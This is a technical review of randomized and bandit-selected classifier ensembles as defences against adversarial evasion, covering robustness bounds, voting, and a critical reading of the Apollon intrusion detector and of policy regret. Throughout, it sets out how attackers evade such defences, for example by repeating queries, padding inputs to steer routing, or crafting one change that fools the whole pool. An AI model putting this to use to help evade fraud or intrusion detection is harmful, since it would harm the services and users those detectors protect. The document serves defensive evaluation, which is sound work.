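The ensemble was 5 points less accurate under attack than the robust network alone, although PGD had shown a gain of 15 points. The ensemble draws the robust network about 90 per cent of the time, and the second network has almost no robustness. If the second network always failed and the first did as well as it does alone, accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.7 = 41.1 per cent, close to the ARC result. Restarting PGD from more random points did not help, because its objective was wrong.

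Switching the attack from PGD to ARC cut accuracy from 43.4 to 14.9 per cent for an ensemble that chose with equal probability among three networks trained by another method. Each network failed completely against input changes crafted to fool it, but resisted those crafted to fool the others about 87 per cent of the time. That resistance had made the ensemble look like a good candidate for random selection.

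Perdomo and Singer had already warned that attacking the average can be arbitrarily ineffective. They also prove that finding the best attack on many classifiers is computationally intractable in general, even if all the classifiers are linear. Accuracy measured under any attack is therefore only an upper limit on true robustness.

A mathematical guarantee avoids this dependence on particular attacks. Pinot and colleagues obtain one by adding random noise to the input of a single classifier instead of drawing among several. If the noise in each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the attacker may move the input a distance of at most a, the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary error rate by no more than

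2Φ(a/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a = σ = 0.5, this is 0.38. The classifier has to work on noisy inputs, so more noise strengthens the guarantee but may cause more ordinary errors. On CIFAR-10, their networks reached over 82 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, with a guarantee of 45 per cent for a = 0.5. Drawing among fixed classifiers has no comparable guarantee, since one small change may fool them all.

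### What better training gains

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper also introduces BARRE, a training method for randomized ensembles. The first network trains on attacked images in the usual way. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on images altered to fool the whole ensemble. Because it is also a target of the attack, the new network keeps some robustness, which BAT's second network lacks.

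With five small networks on CIFAR-10, BARRE raised accuracy under ARC from 42.0 per cent for a single network to 47.4. Five networks that differed only in their random starting values reached 45.8, so most of the gain did not require BARRE. If all five networks had the same risk as the first, 0.58, the lower bound on the ensemble's risk would be 0.58/5, or about 0.12. BARRE's actual risk was 0.53, far above that bound, probably because most successful changes to the inputs fooled several networks at once.

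The strongest argument for BARRE is that it needs only one network call per image. With an ensemble of four networks, it reached 46.4 per cent. Averaging the outputs of four networks trained by a leading method for averaged ensembles gave 46.3 per cent, but required running all four on every image. These figures depend on an attack from the same two researchers, and a stronger attack could lower them.

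Networks trained for averaging can be a poor choice for random selection. With another type of network, the best way to select among five networks trained for averaging was to use each of the first four 25 per cent of the time and never use the fifth. Selecting evenly among all five reduced accuracy under attack from 48.9 to 48.1 per cent.

### The draw must not depend on the input

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) require the router to draw the classifier independently of the input. They call this condition crucial because it prevents the attacker from tampering with the choice. A router that chooses a classifier based on the input's content violates it.

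Suppose the mail service sends messages that are mostly text to H and all others to J. Even if each classifier gets half the calls, as in an even draw, a fraudster can pad a message with text so that it goes to H, as with D earlier. If the padded message still fools H, it gets through every time instead of half the time. Adding some randomness to this routing helps only a little. If the router sends mostly-text messages to H with probability 0.9, the fraudster still succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

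A bandit without context meets the condition for the current message because its probabilities depend only on earlier results. Those may include results from the fraudster's own messages, so the fraudster can still influence the probabilities over time.

The source of randomness matters too. A service might pick the classifier using a hash, a function that turns the text into a seemingly random number. If the fraudster knows the function, they can try a few punctuation changes offline to find a version that goes to H. A secret key prevents this offline search, but the fraudster can still try repeatedly on the live service.

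### Repeated attempts

The adversarial risk gives the attacker one attempt per input, whereas a fraudster can usually send the same message again. Suppose the router draws H, J and L with probability 1/3 each, and the wording fools only H. One attempt succeeds one time in three. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (2/3)⁵ = 0.87

After ten attempts, it is 0.98. If the router had always called J instead, this wording would never have worked.

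Whether retries matter depends on what the attacker needs. A randomized ensemble mainly delays an attacker who only has to deliver one message or break in once. On average, two attempts fail before the first success, so if the service blocks an account after one detected fraud, the fraudster loses an average of two accounts. That may deter fraudsters if accounts are expensive. But an attacker who needs five messages in a row to get through succeeds only (1/3)⁵, or 0.4 per cent, of the time.

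The service could assign each sender one fixed classifier to prevent new draws. But the sender could then find out by trial and error which classifier it is and write inputs to fool it, or open a new account to get another draw.

### Voting and averaging

A majority vote involves no random choice, so an attacker gains nothing by resending the same message. The table compares majority voting with choosing one of three classifiers at random with equal probability, for a message whose wording fools one, two or all three into giving the same wrong label. It shows the percentage of cases in which the message gets through at least once.

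| Classifiers fooled | Random draw, one attempt | Random draw, five attempts | Majority vote, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 87 | 0 |
| 2 | 67 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If few wordings fool two classifiers at once, voting is much safer, especially when the attacker can retry. The random draw does better only in the second row, and that advantage almost disappears after five attempts. It also needs only one call instead of three.

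Averaging the classifiers' outputs can be less robust than voting, because one very confident classifier can outweigh the others. Suppose H and J each give the correct label a probability of 0.6, and a crafted wording makes L give it 0.01. The average is 0.40, so the ensemble picks the wrong label, although two of the three classifiers are right.

This can even make an averaged ensemble riskier than its worst member. Suppose each of three classifiers is vulnerable on a different 20 per cent of messages and is very confident when fooled. Averaging then fails on all 60 per cent. Picking one classifier at random, with equal probability, has a risk of 20 per cent, and the majority vote is never wrong. Voting is not always safe either. If each vulnerable message had a wording that fools two of the three classifiers, the attacker could defeat the vote on 30 per cent of messages, even though each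 classifier's own risk would still be 20 per cent.

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, combined three networks, each trained by a different defensive method on CIFAR-10, and compared majority voting with summing their raw outputs, which gives the same answer as averaging. The vote was right on 57.3 per cent of attacked images, the best single network on 54.9 per cent and the sum on 51.9 per cent. On the images crafted against the sum, two of the networks were still right about two thirds of the time, but the other was right on only 48.8 per cent, and its outputs often outweighed theirs in the sum.

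The advantage was smaller when the networks were about equally robust. In groups of three drawn from five such methods, the best sum tested reached 57.9 per cent and the best vote 59.2 per cent.

The measured accuracy of a vote also depends on the attack. A vote changes abruptly, which leaves an attack no gradient to follow, so earlier researchers attacked the networks' summed outputs instead. A strong attack of this kind on the same three networks left the vote's accuracy at 65.2 per cent. Devvrit and colleagues built attacks for voting, including one that targets, at each step, the least confident of the networks that are still right. This reduced accuracy to 57.3 per cent, so the older approach had overstated robustness by about 8 percentage points.

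### Choosing the most certain model

Another approach runs every model and uses the answer of the most certain one. *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains ten variants of a network to estimate their own uncertainty and selects the least uncertain variant for each image.

This method correctly classified 74.4 per cent of images crafted using other networks, compared with 11.9 per cent for the original network. When the attacker knew all ten variants, accuracy fell to 0.75 per cent. That attack targeted the variants' average output and did not consider the selection rule. It succeeded because it fooled nearly every variant at once, which left few good ones to choose.

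A version that started from a more robust network kept 37.4 per cent accuracy against the same attacker, while an ordinary average of three robust networks kept 48.1 per cent. The selection rule seems to help mainly when the attacker doesn't know the models.

Qin and colleagues describe the choice of variant as dynamic, but the image determines it. Because the choice isn't random, someone with a copy of the models can calculate it in advance. Content-based routing has the same weakness. An attacker could also look for changes to the image that make one variant give a wrong answer with high confidence, but these experiments do not test that.

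Their results also show that random selection needs good individual models. On average, only 6.5 of the ten variants classified an unaltered image correctly. Choosing by uncertainty gave 90.0 per cent accuracy on these images, while combining two variants chosen at random gave 52.6 per cent.

### Drawing several models and letting them vote

Some defences draw a random subset of models and combine their answers. *HybridMTD*, a 2025 conference paper by Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, describes a service that trains ten neural networks, draws four for each input and takes a majority vote, breaking ties at random.

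Suppose a change fools four of the ten networks, all with the same wrong label. Of the 210 ways to draw four networks, 25 include at least three fooled networks and 90 produce a tie. If ties are broken at random, the attack succeeds in (25 + 45)/210, or one third of cases, compared with 40 per cent for a single random network. A vote of all ten would be correct. If the change fools six networks instead, the random vote fails two thirds of the time and the full vote always fails. Drawing four networks is a compromise between drawing one and using all ten. Retries still help the attacker, who has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts when four networks are fooled.

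Tahayori and colleagues tested the method on images, tweets, network records and heart signals. The table shows the percentage of correct labels in four of the tests.

| Data | Attack | One fixed model | One random model | Random four, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Alters the most influential pixels | 0.3 | 74.6 | 94.9 |
| Heart signals | Searches for the smallest effective change | 52.1 | 50.5 | 68.2 |
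| Network records | Crafted on the attacker's own models | 19.6 | 43.1 | 99.8 |
| Tweets | One step along the gradient | 19.7 | 21.4 | 22.2 |

In the tests where the attacker had full access, the attacker knew all ten networks and knew that four would vote, but chose four and crafted changes only against those. The four drawn to vote therefore usually included others. An attacker with this knowledge could have targeted all ten, which Tahayori and colleagues leave to future work. The results on tweets suggest that such an attack might succeed, because changes made for four networks fooled most of the pool there and the vote barely helped. Accuracy on tweets without an attack was 66.1 per cent.

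The result for network records also needs caution. If a random model is right on 43 per cent of altered records, a vote of four from the same pool could be right on at most about 69 per cent, even if the wrong answers never agreed. The reported figures for the single model and the vote probably come from different altered records or a different way of drawing the single model, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of voting.

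Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (June 2026) propose a defence called RESSAP in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. They train ten classifiers on different subsets of the input's features, adding noise to the training data. They favour features that are useful to the original classifier and can change slightly without disrupting it. For each input, the system draws a third of the classifiers and adds up their probabilities.

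RESSAP raised accuracy on unaltered data from the original classifier's 94.2 per cent to 96.5 per cent, and reduced the success rate of attacks from 100 to 32.5 per cent. The random draw accounts for only about 3 points of that 67.5-point drop, because a version that always used all ten classifiers reduced the rate to 35.6 per cent. Choosing the features carefully mattered much more, since the success rate without that step was 51.5 per cent.

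The draw made a larger difference to the attacker's effort. For 78 per cent of inputs, RESSAP took more queries to fool than the original classifier, compared with 65.5 per cent for the version without the draw. These results all come from one artificial dataset of 600 points with ten features and a simple rule for the labels, so they are weak evidence about real mail or network traffic.

The attacker in this test sees only the labels the system returns and searches for the boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" by repeatedly halving an interval. A random draw can return the wrong label near the boundary and send the search into the wrong half. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. An attacker who knew about the randomness could repeat each query and take the most common label. If the more common label appears two thirds of the time, fifteen repetitions identify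 it in about 91 per cent of cases. The search would then need fifteen times as many queries, which a service monitoring its traffic might notice.

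## A test case: the Apollon intrusion detector

Paya, Arroni and colleagues (2024) designed Apollon, a network intrusion detector that uses a bandit directly as a defence against evasion attacks. The detector labels summaries of network connections, called flows, as harmless or malicious. They assume an attacker who sends traffic to the detector, observes the answers and uses them to train a program that disguises malicious flows. They argue that this becomes much harder if a different classifier may answer each time.

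### How Apollon chooses a classifier

The pool has five classifiers: a small neural network, a random forest of 100 decision trees, a single decision tree, naive Bayes and logistic regression. K-means splits the training traffic into two clusters, and each classifier has a separate copy for each cluster, trained only on that cluster's flows. This gives ten copies in all. For each new flow:

1. Apollon finds the cluster that the flow belongs to.
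2. It makes a Thompson sampling draw from the Beta distribution of each of that cluster's five copies.
3. It calls the copy with the highest number. If several tie, it combines their answers.
4. It records whether the label was right.

It is unclear whether step 4 still runs once Apollon is deployed. The published algorithm includes it, and Paya and colleagues describe Apollon as constantly updating. But they write in their discussion of its limitations that at the prediction stage it only samples from distributions defined beforehand.

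Paya and colleagues use clusters mainly to make the system less predictable, but a flow's features determine its cluster, so clustering adds no randomness. An attacker who worked out where the clusters lie could alter a flow to reach the weaker set of copies, much as the fraudster padded messages to reach a weaker classifier.

### Results on ordinary traffic

The main test used CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of simulated office traffic in which about 17 per cent of the flows are malicious. The detection rate is the share of malicious flows that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged flows that really are malicious, and F1 combines the two:

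F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.9991 |
| Decision tree | 0.9980 | 0.9962 | 0.9959 |
| Neural network | 0.9766 | 0.9731 | 0.9760 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9516 | 0.8360 | 0.8858 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.6694 | 0.8049 | 0.6118 |
| Apollon | 0.9740 | 0.9420 | 0.7699 |

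Apollon's F1 of 0.770 is far below the random forest's 0.999. Combined with its detection rate of 0.942, that F1 implies a precision of about 65 per cent, so about one alarm in three was false. The same calculation for the random forest gives about one in 700. Both rates are approximate because the table's figures are averages over several rounds of testing. An operator who has to investigate every alarm would probably disagree with Paya and colleagues' conclusion that Apollon does not compromise performance on normal traffic.

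On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, Apollon was 90.6 per cent accurate. Choosing uniformly at random among its five classifiers would be expected to achieve their average accuracy, 93.4 per cent. Yet Apollon used the random forest alone for 42 per cent of flows and combined it with the decision tree for another 27 per cent, and both classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate. Even if all the remaining flows had gone to naive Bayes, the worst classifier, the overall accuracy would have been about 91.4 per cent. The copies trained on single clusters were probably less accurate than the classifiers trained on all the traffic, but Paya and colleagues do not report the copies' results separately.

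### Results under attack

Paya and colleagues then ran three attacks against each classifier and against Apollon, all trained on CIC-IDS-2017. The attacks need only the detector's answers, not its internal workings:

- ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) makes small changes to an input, measures how the detector's score responds, and uses this to estimate which direction to move in.
- HopSkipJump uses only the final label and searches for the boundary between "malicious" and "harmless".
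- The third attack uses a Wasserstein generative adversarial network (W-GAN). One neural network generates disguised traffic while another learns from the detector's answers and helps to train the first.

The table gives detection rates, with the best of the five single classifiers for each attack.

| Attack | Random forest | Best single classifier | Apollon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0.546 | 0.578 (decision tree) | 0.877 |
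| HopSkipJump | 0 | 0.180 (logistic regression) | 0.526 |
| W-GAN | 0 | 0 (all five) | 0.425 |

Against the W-GAN attack, Apollon still flagged more than 40% of malicious flows, while every classifier used alone missed them all. If such a large advantage held against a more determined attacker, many operators might accept extra false alarms in return.

### What could explain the gain

The bandit's choices hardly changed under attack. The table shows the approximate percentage of flows that went to the random forest, alone or combined with the decision tree.

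| Traffic | Forest and tree combined | Forest alone | All other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| ZOO | 39 | 28 | 33 |
| HopSkipJump | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| W-GAN | 48 | 20 | 32 |

Paya and colleagues explain that Apollon began every experiment with the same distributions, so the gain can't be credited to learning during the attack. Apollon's earlier learning determined the shares in the table, but the results don't show whether those shares were better than equal ones.

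Paya and colleagues credit the uncertainty about which model will answer. This is plausible, because random answers can disrupt the attacks' searches. ZOO compares the detector's scores before and after a tiny change. If a different classifier answers the second query, most of the difference may come from the switch and send ZOO in the wrong direction. HopSkipJump has a similar problem near the decision boundary. At the shares in the table, the chance that ten queries in a row go to the forest, alone or with the tree, is only about 2 per cent.

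But an attack can miss a harmful change that exists, as Dbouk and Shanbhag showed for randomized ensembles. Under HopSkipJump, the forest and the tree together handled 69 per cent of the flows. If an attacker found changes that fool both, Apollon would detect at most 31 per cent, compared with the 53 per cent measured. For ZOO, the limit would be 33 per cent, compared with the 88 per cent measured. HopSkipJump defeated each of the two almost completely when it attacked them separately, though this doesn't prove that one change can fool both.

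The gain could also have come from combining classifiers or from the separately trained copies. A forest and a tree that answer together may catch a flow that evades only one of them, and this would work equally well without randomness. Paya and colleagues tested all these parts together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

### Comparisons that are missing

Paya and colleagues report no test of a router that chooses uniformly at random among the five classifiers. Such a router would be at least as hard to predict as Apollon and would need no bandit. If it had detected as many attacks as Apollon did, the bandit would have contributed nothing to robustness, though it could still have helped keep accuracy high on ordinary traffic.

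They also report no test against an attacker who repeats each query to average out the randomness. Against Apollon, this might take fairly few repetitions. Suppose the forest and tree agree on a flow and every other classifier always gives the opposite answer. With the shares from the HopSkipJump test, the most common label in fifteen repetitions would still match the forest's about 94 per cent of the time. The attacker could then run the usual search against a nearly fixed target.

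The attacks were also short. ZOO and HopSkipJump ran for up to 100 iterations, and the W-GAN attack trained for 100 passes through its data. Paya and colleagues expect longer attacks to do better, and they describe Apollon's purpose as making attacks slower and more expensive. But the tests measure success after a fixed effort, not the effort needed to succeed, so they don't show how much Apollon slows attacks. In their review of earlier work, Paya and colleagues criticise defences that confuse attackers without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. The same criticism applies to Apollon, which leaves its classifiers unchanged.

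The Apollon paper excludes attackers with full knowledge of the models as unrealistic. An outsider may never see the detector's code, but could still train a random forest and a decision tree on similar public data, craft traffic that fools both, and try it on Apollon without learning anything from its random answers.

### Figures that do not fit together

Apollon's published rule combines classifiers only when their random draws tie. The draws come from Beta distributions, which are continuous, so the probability of a tie is zero in theory. Limited numerical precision makes ties possible on a computer, but they should be extremely rare. Yet in the tests on CIC-IDS-2017, Apollon combined the forest and tree for between 36 and 48 per cent of the flows.

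The other choices are also surprising. In a training example from Paya and colleagues, the two clusters contain about 275,000 and 359,000 flows. If each classifier's record covered 275,000 flows, the standard deviation of its distribution would be about 0.00004 for the forest and 0.00009 for the tree. Their accuracies differ by 0.0016, so the forest would have the higher draw practically every time. The reported shares therefore suggest much shorter records or a different rule.

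Rounding the draws to two decimal places could explain the ties, since accurate classifiers would often both get 1.00. The program may also have counted small differences as ties or treated combinations as separate arms. Paya and colleagues describe none of these. They call the combination method bagging, which normally trains versions of one model on random samples of the data and pools their answers. They don't say what happens when a forest and a tree disagree.

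The second oddity is that the results contradict the description of the test data. Paya and colleagues state that the data for the attack tests contained only attacks. Accuracy and detection rate would then be equal, because flagging a flow would always be correct. Under HopSkipJump, however, the random forest had an accuracy of 0.5001 and a detection rate of 0. It must have been correct only on harmless flows, so at least half of the data was harmless. The tables also report AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious flow above a random harmless one. AUC cannot be calculated without harmless flows.

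The figures don't all fit a test with equal numbers of harmless and malicious flows, every malicious one altered, either. Paya and colleagues may have meant this, and the detection rates would then still mean what they appear to mean. But under HopSkipJump, Apollon's accuracy of 0.755 would imply that 97 per cent of its alarms were correct, whereas its F1 of 0.561 would imply only 60 per cent.

A smaller problem is that in the tests on ordinary traffic, Apollon's detection rate equals its AUC to four digits on all three datasets. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless flows it lets through. If the detection rate equals the AUC, that share must equal them too, and so must accuracy. But on CIC-IDS-2017, accuracy was 0.974, while the detection rate and AUC were both 0.942. The reported "detection rate" may be the average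 of the rates for malicious and harmless flows, so the share of ordinary attacks that Apollon caught is uncertain.

None of this proves that Apollon failed to resist the attacks, and its results differ from the single classifiers' by much more than rounding error. But the published algorithm may not be the method that produced those results, and someone would have to repeat the tests with a documented selection rule and test set before relying on the exact figures.

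### A larger pool or a better rule?

L. T.'s thesis, *Weiterentwicklung und Evaluation eines adversarial robusten Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), extended Apollon with more classifiers and replaced its selection rule with alternatives that included epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. On CIC-IDS-2017, the larger pool markedly improved accuracy and resistance to black-box attacks. The new selection rules improved robustness only occasionally. This suggests that the choice of classifiers matters more than the choice of bandit algorithm.

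The thesis lists Thompson sampling as a replacement, which is odd because Apollon was supposed to use it already. The program L. T. started from may have used another rule, which might also explain the unexpected ties.

*IDS-Anta* (2024) describes another defence for intrusion detectors that uses Thompson sampling. It adds ant colony optimisation, a search method modelled on how ants find short paths. Combining several methods again makes it harder to isolate what the bandit contributes.

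### A bandit compared with random choice

Chen (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Arm Bandit Framework for Detecting Network Intrusions in Real Time*, made the comparison with uniform random choice that is missing from the Apollon tests, but only on ordinary intrusion data. The method uses a bandit to choose among a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that correct one another's errors. (The abstract lists a recurrent neural network in place of the nearest-neighbour classifier.)

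Over ten runs on CIC-IDS-2017, the average F1 was 0.969 for the bandit, 0.950 for the random forest alone and 0.939 for a uniform random choice among the three models. These results suggest that the bandit found the better models and used them more often than chance would.

The evidence for an advantage over a single model is weaker. Chen did not report results for XGBoost alone, which may have done better than the random forest, or say how much the results varied between the ten runs. In a separate comparison of bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling came first with 0.963, and it isn't clear which algorithm achieved the 0.969.

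The rewards were also unusually good. After choosing a model, the router received that model's F1 score on a labelled validation set, which Chen updated periodically. A service with such a set could score all three models on it and would hardly need a bandit. A deployed intrusion detector may never receive feedback on the attacks it missed. Chen acknowledges that depending on past feedback makes new kinds of attack difficult to recognise.

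Chen tested no evasion attacks, so the 0.030 advantage over random choice says nothing about which would be harder to fool.

### Choosing a defence with a trained classifier

*DYNAMITE* selects a defence for each input without using a bandit. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) applied nine existing defences to altered network traffic, recorded which worked best on each sample, and trained XGBoost to predict the best defence from the sample's features. The selector therefore learns from full feedback in advance, and its choice for each input is fixed once it is deployed.

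The altered traffic came from six attack methods, each at four strengths. The selector was trained on one strength and tested on the other three. The table gives the F1 score in per cent, calculated separately for each class of traffic and then averaged.

| Method | UNSW-NB15 | WUSTL-IIoT |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.1 | 32.3 |
| Random defence | 61.6 | 49.9 |
| Best single defence | 69.6 | 58.5 |
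| DYNAMITE | 77.5 | 66.7 |
| Best defence for each attack dataset | 79.2 | 75.2 |

DYNAMITE gained about eight points over the best single defence on both datasets. The abstract gives a much larger figure, 65.8 per cent, which is the average relative improvement across the six attacks on WUSTL-IIoT alone. DeepFool accounts for most of that average, because F1 under that attack rose from 5.6 to 25.4, an increase of 352 per cent. The other five improvements average about 8.5 per cent. In two of the twelve combinations of attack and dataset, the best single defence did slightly better than DYNAMITE.

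Random choice did worse than the best single defence on both datasets. This doesn't contradict the case for randomness, because Chen and colleagues describe no attacker who knew about the selector or adapted to the chosen defence.

The same omission limits the evidence for DYNAMITE. The training and test data contained the same six attack methods, so the selector had to recognise familiar attacks at new strengths. It might do much worse against an unfamiliar method. An attacker with a copy of the selector could also predict or steer its choice, as with other routers that read the input.

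Apollon needs no examples of evasion attacks for training, which Paya and colleagues present as an advantage. DYNAMITE must be trained on many such examples, but it learns from them which defence best resists crafted inputs, something a bandit cannot learn from ordinary traffic.

Another option is to strengthen the classifiers. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection*, combined five classifiers by a weighted vote, added altered examples to the training data, and simplified the inputs to remove small changes. They report 98.73 per cent accuracy under several attacks together and conclude that their system surpasses Apollon. The two systems' figures are not directly comparable, however, because theirs come from CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 and Apollon's published attack results come from CIC-IDS-2017. Any test of Apollon should still include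 a fixed ensemble like this, because an operator could use it instead.

### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test would have to separate the effects of learning, randomness, combination and clustering. It would also need attackers who know how the defence works. The following controls would cover the main gaps:

1. **Uniform random choice.** Every classifier in the same pool gets the same probability. If this does as well under attack, the bandit's preferences add no robustness.
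2. **Fixed probabilities.** One version draws from the bandit's final probabilities without any further updates, and another keeps learning. The difference shows whether learning during the attack helps.
3. **Every component alone.** Each classifier and each cluster's copy should face attacks crafted against itself, against the others and against the whole system. This would show whether Apollon's copies were more robust or whether the search simply failed.
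4. **Combinations without randomness.** The test should include a majority vote of the whole pool, the forest and tree together on every flow, and an ensemble trained to resist attacks. All of these may cost more per flow, so the test should report computing time as well.
5. **One cluster instead of two.** Running the same bandit without clusters would show what the separate copies contribute.
6. **An attacker who averages.** The attacker repeats queries until the most common label is reasonably certain. The results should give the success rate for several numbers of queries, including the repetitions.
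7. **An attacker who knows the pool.** The attacker looks for one change that fools as many of the likely classifiers as possible. For neural networks, attacks designed for randomized ensembles, such as ARC, are a starting point. Decision trees need other methods because they have no useful gradients.
8. **Repeated delivery.** If one successful intrusion is enough, the test should count how often at least one of several attempts gets through. At Apollon's detection rate of 0.526 under HopSkipJump, five independent attempts with a typical altered flow would succeed at least once about 96 per cent of the time.
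9. **Realistic feedback.** Labels should arrive late, and most missed attacks should never produce one. A bandit that receives the true label of every crafted flow immediately has an advantage that few operators could provide.
10. **Clear data and several runs.** The test set needs a stated mix of harmless and malicious flows, with false alarms reported separately from missed attacks. Paya and colleagues used one random seed, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the results depend on chance.

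The altered flows must also still work as attacks. A slightly altered photograph still shows the same object, but altering a network flow can break the intrusion. Paya and colleagues tried to preserve the key characteristics of the original attacks. Replaying the altered traffic on a test network would show whether they succeeded.

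## Attackers who change their behaviour in response

Fraudsters notice which messages get through and send more like them. If the service changes its classifiers, they change their wording. The router's losses therefore depend on its earlier choices. This undermines ordinary regret, which compares the router with the best single model on the same losses, even though attackers might have responded differently to that model. A router can have almost no regret and still suffer heavy losses that it could have avoided.

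### Low regret, heavy losses

Suppose the mail service uses one classifier per day. On an ordinary day A is wrong on 5 messages per hundred, B on 10 and C on 15. But A's rejection notices include a score that shows how suspicious each message looked. Fraudsters use these scores to write the next day's messages, so on the day after the service uses A, every classifier is wrong on 40 messages per hundred.

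A service that always uses model A makes 40 errors per hundred messages. Models B and C would have made as many on the same messages, so the regret is zero. But if the service had always used B, the attackers would have sent different messages, and it would have made only 10 errors per hundred.

Arora and colleagues explain that ordinary regret compares the router's choices with alternatives as if the attacker would have behaved the same way in either case. An algorithm can therefore keep its regret low by provoking attacks that make every alternative look bad.

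In this example, keeping regret low requires bad choices. On the day after B, A would make only 5 errors per hundred, so staying with B adds to the regret. To keep regret low, the service has to use A on about half of all days or more, and it then averages at least 22.5 errors per hundred. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that against some opponents, any sequence of choices with low regret does badly once the opponent's reactions are counted, and any sequence that does well by that measure has high regret.

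### Policy regret

Policy regret makes the comparison that the service cares about. Write ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the loss in round t after the router has chosen a₁ to aₜ. After T rounds, the policy regret is

P(T) = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a)

The second sum is the loss the router would have had if it had used model a from the beginning and the attacker had reacted to that. Ordinary regret instead sums ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a), which changes only the current choice. The two regrets are equal against an oblivious attacker. In the example, policy regret is 30 errors per hundred messages for always using A and zero for always using B.

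A service can't work out its policy regret from old messages, even if it runs every classifier on them. It would need to know which messages fraudsters would have sent if it had used B all along.

### Why no router can guarantee it

Arora and colleagues prove that for every bandit algorithm there is an adaptive attacker who makes policy regret grow linearly. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a model y that the router might call first, and let p be the probability that it does.
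2. Set all losses in the first round to 0.
3. If the router's first call was to y, set the loss of every model to 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, set them all to 0.

The router's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always using any model other than y would have resulted in no loss. The policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1). With three classifiers, at least one has a probability of 1/3 or more of being chosen first, so the attacker can cause an expected 333,000 errors in a million messages. The ordinary regret is zero, because all models have the same loss in every round.

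The attacker needs to know the router's first-round probabilities in advance, but only needs to see which model was drawn afterwards. The router's first choice determines all the losses, so nothing it learns later can help, even with full feedback.

This attacker behaves strangely for a fraudster, because someone who could make every classifier fail would have no reason to spare the service after a different first choice. If they attacked regardless of the first choice, every fixed model would lose as much as the router, so the policy regret would be zero even though every fraudulent message got through. Low policy regret therefore doesn't mean that a service is safe.

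More realistically, the leak may be permanent. Suppose that using A even once reveals enough for an attacker to fool the whole pool from then on. Unless the router is given this information in advance, it can learn it only by using A, which causes the leak.

### Copying Exp3's calculations

The attacker in the proof reacts only to the first round, which it has to remember forever. Arora and colleagues also describe an attacker who responds to Exp3 continuously. In each round, this attacker sets the loss of model i to pᵢ, the probability that Exp3 is about to call that model. For the mail service, this loss can represent the chance that a crafted message gets past classifier i.

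They state that Exp3's probabilities converge to uniform. In the version of Exp3 described earlier, this happens because each call adds exactly 1 to the called model's estimated total loss. When the router calls model i, it divides the loss, pᵢ, by the probability of calling that model, which is also pᵢ. The models it has called most often therefore have the highest estimated losses, so it calls them less, and the calls even out.

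The router's expected loss in each round is Σ pᵢ². With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. With equal probabilities it is 1/3, the lowest possible value for three models. Over a million messages, Exp3's expected loss is therefore at least 333,000.

Now suppose the router always calls A, and the attacker runs Exp3's calculation on that history. After n calls, A's estimated total is n and the others' totals are still 0, so A's loss is

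e^(−ηn) / (e^(−ηn) + 2)

With the usual step size for a million messages, η = 0.00086, this starts at 1/3 and falls below 0.01 after about 4,600 messages. The total loss over the million messages is about 470. Exp3's policy regret is therefore more than 332,000, although its ordinary regret is at most about 2,570.

### Following the favourite

A always does well in that example because the attacker assumes that Exp3 would have stopped choosing it. A real fraudster would notice that A was still reading every message.

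A more plausible fraudster targets the classifier the service uses most. If each wording fools only one classifier, the fraudster's success rate equals the most-used classifier's share of the calls, as in the game with H and J.

Against this attacker, always using the same model is the worst policy, so the best fixed model is too weak a benchmark. A router could have negative policy regret and still do much worse than an even draw. One remedy is to treat each set of probabilities as an arm, so that the even draw is an arm alongside "always A". *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that minimising policy regret then means finding the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, provided the attacker always gives the most damaging response to the current policy.

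To copy Exp3 exactly, a fraudster would need its settings and its complete record, including results from other people's messages, and would have to separately control each classifier's chance of failing. To follow the favourite, the fraudster needs only a wording that fools each classifier and a rough idea of how often the router calls each one. They can estimate a classifier's share of calls by repeatedly sending the wording that fools it and counting how many messages get through. With 400 test messages, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. The fraudster doesn't need to know which bandit algorithm the router uses, but the test messages might attract attention.

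### Holding each choice for a batch

Low policy regret becomes possible if the attacker reacts only to the router's last m choices. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm such as Exp3:

1. The algorithm chooses a model.
2. The router calls that model for the next τ messages without updating anything.
3. The algorithm receives the average loss over the batch as a single result and chooses again.

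If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds and τ is larger than m, the policy regret is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The algorithm makes only T/τ choices, but each one affects τ messages, which gives the first term. The second term accounts for the attacker's first m responses in each batch, which may still depend on the previous model. The last term covers an incomplete batch at the end.

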